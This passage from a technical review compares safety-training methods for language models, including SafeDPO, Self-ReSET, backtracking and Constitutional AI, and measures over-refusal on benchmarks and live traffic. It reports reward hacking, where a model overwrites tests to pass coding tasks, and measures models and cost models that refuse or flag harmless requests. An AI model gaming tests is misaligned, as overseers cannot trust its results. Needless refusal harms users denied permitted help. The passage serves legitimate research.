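| Harmful | Harmful | Discard the pair |

Kim and colleagues prove that training on the edited pairs has the same optimum as forbidding harmful answers outright. If harmful answers have a reward of minus infinity, a safe answer always beats a harmful one, and pairs of two harmful answers are excluded.

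For a pair with a safe answer $y_w$ and a harmful answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\Delta\right)$$

Pairs of two safe answers use the same loss without the margin Δ. The margin makes training push harder towards the optimum, where harmful answers already have zero probability, but doesn't change the optimum itself. With the main experiments' values of Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one would have to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ before the push fell to half its full strength, so in practice it never weakens. At Δ = 50, the model became noticeably less helpful.

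Kim and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project. The table gives the share of answers that a separate cost model scored as harmless. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model is at 0 and ordinary DPO is at 10.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 38.6% | 10.0 |
| Same, without pairs whose preferred answer is harmful | 50.5% | 9.0 |
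| DPO on harmlessness | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| DPO on harmlessness, with Δ = 10 | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Reversing the pairs that rewarded harmful answers worked far better than removing them, which helped only a little because it provided much less training signal against those answers. This fits the theory that dropping a blocked answer from the loss leaves most of its probability in place.

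DPO trained on harmlessness did almost as well as SafeDPO once it had the same margin, so the edits account for only part of SafeDPO's advantage over that method.

A wrong safety label can make SafeDPO train the model in the wrong direction. If a rater marks a good answer as harmful and the other answer is safe, SafeDPO trains the model to prefer the other one, and the margin strengthens that push. Like an informed filter, SafeDPO treats a doubtful answer and a catastrophic one alike. The model also learns nothing from a pair of harmful answers, even if one is far worse.

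SafeDPO needs no guard after training, and all these tests measured the policy alone.

### Learning to recover from unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a clever prompt can lead that reasoning astray. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, use a guard to find the places where this happens and then train the model to recover from them:

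1. The model reasons about a training prompt while Qwen3Guard checks every token.
2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the system cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the prompt and the unsafe beginning.
3. Later, the model has to continue several times from that stored beginning.
4. A continuation earns 1 if it ends in a safe answer to a harmful prompt, or in a safe answer that doesn't refuse a harmless prompt. Otherwise it earns 0.

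The store has limited room and discards its oldest entries first, so the examples stay close to the mistakes the current policy makes. The training loss covers only the new continuation, so the model learns to recover from the unsafe beginning, but these runs don't penalise it for writing that beginning.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain reinforcement learning used the same algorithm without stored beginnings. RECAP is an earlier method that trains on a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. The first three columns show the share of safe answers to harmful requests, and the last shows the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered.

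| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 70.5% | 66.4% | 95.2% |
| RECAP | 86.9% | 74.9% | 69.5% | 94.0% |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1% | 91.3% | 82.4% | 96.4% |

The stored beginnings made no real difference on HarmBench's direct requests, but they helped a lot against jailbreaks, where reasoning is more likely to go wrong midway. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set, so Fortress is the better test of resistance to new attacks.

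The guard doesn't intervene in the finished model's answers, so the improvement is in the weights. But Zhang and colleagues also tested reasoning that turns harmful gradually, with each step playing down the danger. This model recovered in only 23.5% of those cases, compared with 3% for plain reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-8B, a different starting model, Self-ReSET made refusals slightly more common, and the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 98.8% to 96.4%.

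The design limits the damage from the guard's mistakes. A false alarm adds a harmless beginning to the store, but the reward still depends on the final answer, so a model that continues from that beginning and refuses a harmless request gets no reward. If the guard misses unsafe reasoning, the model misses a chance to be trained to recover from it. Errors by the checker that scores final answers affect training more directly, because they enter the reward.

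### Learning to take words back

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) teach a model to delete its own harmful text. The model learns to write a command that specifies the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. A small program outside the model then removes those tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues writing.

To create examples, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers. Since they had the original answer, they knew exactly where the model should backtrack and how it should continue. They fine-tuned on 300,000 such examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a language model as the critic:

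| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes only safe text | +1 |
| Writes harmful text and deletes it, then continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in place | −1 |

A harmful passage followed by a good correction receives the same reward as an answer that was safe from the start. This is the language-model version of crediting a blocked action with its replacement's reward, and in theory the reward does not push the policy to stop producing the harmful draft.

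On harmful requests from the LMSYS collection, the original model gave harmful answers 24% of the time and the trained model 1% of the time. When Sel and colleagues prevented the trained model from writing the deletion command, its rate rose to 18%. Most of the harmful behaviour was therefore still in the weights, and deletion kept it from reaching the user.

The deletion command comes from the model, so someone who can only send prompts can't switch it off directly. In one test, the success rate of an attack that optimised its prompts to suppress the command stayed below 5%. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer could ban the command or read the deleted text.

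Plain reinforcement learning with the same critic but no rewards for deletion reduced harmful answers only from 24% to 22%. This baseline is the study's closest test of a soft harm penalty, but it looks weak. In the Self-ReSET experiments, plain reinforcement learning cut harmful answers on HarmBench from about 77% to 14%. The algorithms, models and prompts differ, but the gap suggests that better settings could have improved Sel and colleagues' baseline.

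If the critic misses a harmful passage, it rewards the model for leaving the passage in and penalises it for deleting it, and if it wrongly flags harmless text, it rewards the model for deleting good material. Still, when Sel and colleagues replaced their critic, which was about 98% accurate on a small test set, with one that was 82% accurate, the share of harmful answers rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%. The fine-tuning examples probably helped, because the researchers had placed the harmful passages in them themselves and the loss included those examples throughout training.

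Scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed the same after training. Those tests don't measure over-refusal, or how often the model deletes harmless text about a sensitive subject.

### Training on rewritten answers

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known method for training on rewrites. As *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, the process starts with a model trained only to be helpful. That model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer against a written principle, and revises it. Developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its judgements replace human harmlessness ratings in reinforcement learning.

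The first stage only trains the model to imitate a filter's output. In the mould example, the reward-only policy gives the harmful answer 78% of the time, the safe answer 17% and a refusal 4%. If a perfect reviser turned every harmful draft into the safe answer, about 96% of the training answers would be safe and helpful. If it turned half of the harmful drafts into refusals instead, 43% of the training answers would be refusals, and the model would learn to refuse about that often.

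Fine-tuning also teaches the model to imitate any harmful drafts the critic misses. If the critic missed one harmful draft in ten, about 8% of the training answers would be harmful. A penalty-based method that missed the same harm would only fail to discourage those answers, though any reward for helpfulness could still reinforce them.

Newer versions mostly change where the principles come from. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives them from the reasons people give for their preferences, and fine-tunes a Mistral model on the original prompts and revised answers. Its reviser has instructions to refuse unsafe requests and keep answers short, so the model may learn to be brief as well as safe. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) trains mental-health chatbots in the same two stages and compares vague principles with specific ones.

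*Statutory AI* (2026) uses articles of the penal code as principles for critique and revision. Its designers chose the relevant articles for each category of request, so no article applies to a request outside those categories. A reviser can correct only the kinds of harm its rules cover, and a model trained on its revisions would inherit the gaps.

### The closest comparisons with an adaptive multiplier

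No published experiment appears to compare a self-adjusting multiplier with a blocking filter in language-model training using the same starting model and harm scorer. Kim and colleagues came closest when they compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF using the same starting model and dataset.

| Measure | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, by human judges | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| Helpful answers, by human judges | 49.7% | 49.9% |
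| Harmless answers to unsafe XSTest prompts | 84.5% | 100% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 3.2% | 12.4% |

The human judges saw answers to 100 questions from the same dataset as the training data and found almost no difference between the two models. On XSTest, whose prompts were new to both models, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused about four times as many harmless requests as the other model.

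Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, which they think makes the model cautious in borderline cases. In theory, however, forbidding harmful answers doesn't make refusals more likely relative to safe, helpful answers. The network more likely generalised its refusals from dangerous requests to harmless ones with similar wording, and the large margin may have encouraged this.

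The comparison may also be unfair to Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues reduced its batch size to 8 to fit it into memory, which could have made its training less stable. However, they also found that Safe RLHF had overfitted to its own scoring models. A cost model very similar to the one used in its training gave it an average harmlessness score of 11.8, compared with 7.7 for SafeDPO, but this lead disappeared with independent judges.

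Chittepu and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained Llama 3.2-3B with both Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on another shared dataset, as baselines for their work on choosing λ without retraining. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, whether judged by separate reward and cost models or by GPT-4o-mini. SafeDPO had no public code, so they wrote their own version, and differences in the implementation could have affected its performance.

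They also found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. A language-model judge may therefore overrate the helpfulness of safer answers, which makes it poorly suited to measuring a trade-off between the two.

Neither study isolates the effect of using a hard rule instead of a penalty. Safe RLHF generates new answers during training and learns from continuous scores, while SafeDPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and yes-or-no labels. Any of these differences could explain the results.

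Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, offers a cleaner design. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a monitor to flag cheating, then either subtracts a fixed penalty or drops the flagged answers from the loss. In one task, the model Qwen3-4B can pass coding problems by overwriting the tests. When the monitor flags many answers, dropping them leaves some groups with very few answers to compare, which distorts the advantages and shrinks the effective batch. However, the penalty doesn't adapt like λ, and the monitor flags cheating rather than harmful advice.

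*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares penalties during reinforcement learning with removing bad examples beforehand. Its 7-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat from its fine-tuning data. Penalties brought cheating below 20% while the model continued to improve at the real task. Removing every cheating example before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout, because the model then had no examples to learn it from. Removing bad pairs achieved little in the SafeDPO experiment because Alpaca-7B already gave harmful answers before its preference training began, and removing pairs couldn't take that behaviour away.

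## Measured over-refusal in benchmarks and in deployment

Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO refused far more of the harmless prompts in XSTest than Safe RLHF did. Refusal rates depend heavily on which prompts a test contains and what counts as a refusal. For trained policies, nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks of harmless requests that look dangerous, which models refuse far more often than ordinary requests. For output filters, Anthropic has also published refusal rates on real traffic.

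### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as killing a Python process. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or the private details of a fictional character. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person".

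Two annotators read each answer and marked it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model declines but then answers. An answer that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal, so some of the redirecting answers that OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards would count as refusals.

In 2023, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions in XSTest and partially refused another 22%. When Röttger and colleagues removed Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, full refusals fell to 14%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the system prompt accounted for more than half of the full refusals. Adding a safety instruction to a Mistral model raised its full refusals from 1% to 10%. Anyone comparing two training methods on XSTest therefore has to use the same instructions for both.

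*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used automatically generated prompts, which allowed a much larger collection of 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, a borderline question that a model should answer.

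The hard subset consists of prompts that widely used models tend to refuse, so refusal rates on it are very high. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the starting model already refused 53% of these prompts. The paper's safety training raised this to 66%, an increase of only 13 percentage points, so the final rate alone overstates the training's effect. A rival method that made the model about equally resistant to attacks led it to refuse almost all of the prompts.

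### Rankings that change with the benchmark

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two other collections. A language model classified each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, XSTest | Harmful answers to toxic OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
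| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 0% | 29.7% |

Airavata had by far the highest refusal rate on OR-Bench, but 13 other models refused more often than it did on XSTest. Llama-3-8B refused more than twice as often as Teuken on OR-Bench and less than half as often on XSTest. The two benchmarks test different weaknesses. Most XSTest questions are short and seem unsafe because of one misleading word or setting, while OR-Bench has more borderline requests, such as one for help with a website for "debatable content" and free speech.

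The XSTest percentages in this audit are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the calculation divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high (7.6% for Llama-3-8B, for example), though the ranking stays the same.

Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving harmful answers. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata did badly on both. The comparison covers finished models from different developers, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off within one system. Lowering a filter's threshold still makes it block more harmless text.

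An overall refusal rate can also hide large differences between topics. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

### Judges agree on refusals more than on harm

Al Hasan and Biswas had a second language model judge all the answers. The two judges' refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, the judges put over-refusal at 8.6% and 8.7%, and harmful answers at 0.1% and 1.1%.

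Most of the disagreement was over answers that gave partial or indirect help, or that opened with a warning and then complied. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, but judging harm requires deciding how much help is too much. The gap may also be partly statistical, because many models had harm rates near zero, where small disagreements weaken the correlation a lot.

A human check didn't settle which judge was right. One of the researchers read 50 answers on which the judges disagreed and reported siding with one judge 47 times and with the other 41 times. The researcher could side with only one judge on each answer, so the two counts should total no more than 50. At least one of them must be wrong or describe something else.

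A difference of several points in over-refusal between soft constraints and filters is therefore likely to persist under another judge, but a similar difference in harmful answers may not.

### False alarms by the Safe RLHF cost model

Under a soft constraint, over-refusal can start in the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* audits the cost model from Safe RLHF, reporting harm scores from 0 to 1. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock and was told that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model gave this useless but harmless advice a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a flat refusal to explain how to trick officials into revealing data, and 0.60 to an account of how forensic laboratories detect poison.

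The researchers attribute these scores to words such as "lock picking", "dangerous" and "unethical". Their replacement classifier rated all three answers safe. They also compared the two cost models on XSTest. Human evaluators judged the same answers.

| Answers written by | Judge | Correct answers to 250 safe prompts | Correct refusals of 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF cost model | 18 | 14 |
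| | Replacement cost model | 225 | 187 |
| | People | 221 | 179 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF cost model | 86 | 51 |
| | Replacement cost model | 241 | 193 |
| | People | 225 | 191 |

The Safe RLHF cost model accepted very few answers of any kind. Its count of correct refusals was low, presumably because it scored many refusals as harmful. On 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own test data, it flagged all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The replacement model, trained on the same data for this test, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 harmful ones.

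These counts record only which side of the threshold each answer fell on, so they don't establish that keywords are the cause. A cost model that rated every answer somewhat too high would produce the same pattern but affect training differently. If every cost is too high by the same amount, the multiplier λ rises too far, but the ranking of answers by cost stays the same. If certain words raise the cost, the policy learns to avoid those words and many useful answers that contain them.

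The audit also conflicts with the original study. Dai and colleagues reported that the sign of their cost gave the right label for 86% of answers, but the audit's figures for the test data come to 58%. The gap could come from different versions of the model or the data, or from converting raw costs to a scale between 0 and 1.

### Can ranking make a safe answer look harmful?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also gives a theoretical reason for the false alarms, the worked example in which a safe answer ends up with a cost of +0.1. The even safer answer beside it has a cost of −0.9. With N comparisons and K labels, the first answer's cost c settles where the pull of the rankings equals the pull of the labels:

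$$\sigma(c)=\frac{N}{K}\,\big(1-\sigma(c+0.9)\big)$$

Since N = K(K − 1)/2, the cost is −0.45 with three answers, about +0.1 with five and +0.3 with six. Dai and colleagues sampled three to six answers per prompt, so by this calculation the effect could easily have occurred.

But the calculation counts each label only once. The loss that Dai and colleagues published includes the labels of both answers in every comparison, so the labels gain weight as fast as the rankings do. N/K is then effectively 1, and the cost stays at −0.45 however many answers there are. The rankings still raise a safe answer's cost towards zero, but in this example they can't raise it above zero, so the measured false alarms probably have another cause.

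The researchers who ran the audit were proposing a rival method, and their own evaluators supplied the human verdicts. The evaluators labelled an answer unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intentions. This broad definition of harm makes more of the old cost model's alarms correct, so it doesn't explain that model's false alarms. But it does make the replacement strict. When a writer asked how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance, the answer mentioned secret codes, messages hidden in art and private networks. The evaluators labelled it unsafe, and the replacement gave it a score of 0.99. A policy trained against that score would learn to refuse requests that many people would consider harmless.

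### From false alarms to refusals

A policy can refuse far less often than its cost model's false-alarm rate would suggest. The Safe RLHF cost model rejected 232 of its policy's 250 answers to safe XSTest prompts, a false-alarm rate of about 93% if all the answers were harmless. Human evaluators found that the policy failed to answer 29 of those prompts, or 11.6%. The policy trained with the far more accurate replacement cost model and the fixed penalty failed on 25, or 10%, and the difference of four prompts could be chance.

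A false alarm favours refusals only if the cost model scores the refusal as less harmful than the safe answer, as in the three-answer mould example. This cost model often flagged refusals too.

Few other studies report how often a policy trained with a self-adjusting multiplier refuses harmless requests. Kim and colleagues measured 3.2% for Safe RLHF on XSTest, less than a third of the 11.6% here for nominally the same method and benchmark. The two studies used different trained models and judged refusals differently. In Han's experiments, the policy with both repairs refused 4% of the risky-looking questions from MOSSBench. On this evidence, a soft constraint can keep over-refusal on such benchmarks to a few percent, but the rate varies a lot between implementations.

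### Filters on real traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer at every token, stopping the answer if the score got too high.

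Their early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had prioritized blocking attacks. They then added many more examples of permitted content and reset the thresholds. With rules covering only chemical weapons, the new filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

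The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% on the same kind of traffic when its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The broader coverage came with several times as many wrongly blocked requests, even though all of these subjects are rare in everyday use. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so the errors affect some users more than others.

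In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both refusals and costs. They tested their final system in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a filter scores live traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The table compares this system with their earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost, oldest design = 100 | Refusals on production traffic |
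|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe is a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activations. The model already computes these to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of those cases. If the oldest design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final one would add less than 1%.

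The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the effect of the new designs. Even the oldest design in this table, which works much like the 2025 system, refused only 0.073% of queries. The 2025 figure was also a share of conversations, while the 2026 figure is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. Two of the earlier designs in the 2026 comparison refused slightly less than the final system, whose clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

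### What deployment rates leave out

These filters target a narrow class of content. A general filter for violence, drugs, self-harm and crime would have to classify borderline text far more often. The general-purpose guards in *FreoStream*, for instance, had over-refusal rates of 11% and 28%, though these were measured on benchmarks of sensitive requests.

Anthropic's filters also ran on finished models that already had safety training. The 0.38 points are on top of the refusals the model would have made by itself. Neither study used the filters to block answers during training, so the results don't show whether doing so would make a policy more or less likely to refuse harmless requests.

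A training loop would also give the filter a different mix of prompts. Safety training sets contain many harmful requests, and developers often choose the harmless ones because they look dangerous. If an informed filter wrongly blocks 5% of the answers to these harmless requests, the learner receives a false penalty for each blocked answer.

### Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one

Even a very low error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, close to the 2025 figure. Even if the filter catches every harmful request, it blocks about four harmless requests for each harmful one.

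In general, if a share p of requests is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful request received is

$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{p}$$

| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 1 in 100 is harmful | 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

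Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably much rarer than 1 in 1,000, so most of what a filter for them blocks could be harmless even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A developer may still accept that, because one successful request could do enormous damage, while a wrong block usually wastes some of a user's time. The same share of wrong blocks would be much harder to justify in a filter for rude language.

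The same arithmetic applies to a policy that refuses requests itself. If a policy trained with a harm cost refuses 0.4% of harmless requests, it also turns away four harmless users for every harmful one at this base rate.

### Why benchmark and traffic rates don't compare

The 11.6% for the Safe RLHF policy and the 0.05% for Anthropic's filter do not show that filters refuse less, because every question in XSTest resembles a dangerous one and most real requests do not. A model can therefore refuse many benchmark prompts but few real requests. Suppose a model refuses 53% of prompts like those in OR-Bench's hard subset and nothing else. It refuses about 0.05% of its traffic if 1 request in 1,000 is of that kind, and about 1% if 1 in 50 is.

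Sharma and colleagues accounted for this difference in their thresholds. They allowed the filters to add up to 5 percentage points to refusals on OR-Bench, but only 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Refusal rates can also differ between two samples of ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues set the two single-stage designs in their table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these designs refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

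The rates also measure different things. Benchmark prompts are harmless by design, so every refusal is a mistake. Real traffic contains some harmful requests, and a flag rate includes those the filter correctly stopped. A benchmark score for a policy counts all its refusals, whereas the 0.38 points count only the refusals that the filters added. To predict a traffic rate from a benchmark, a developer would need to know what share of real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and that share differs between a homework helper and a chemistry assistant.
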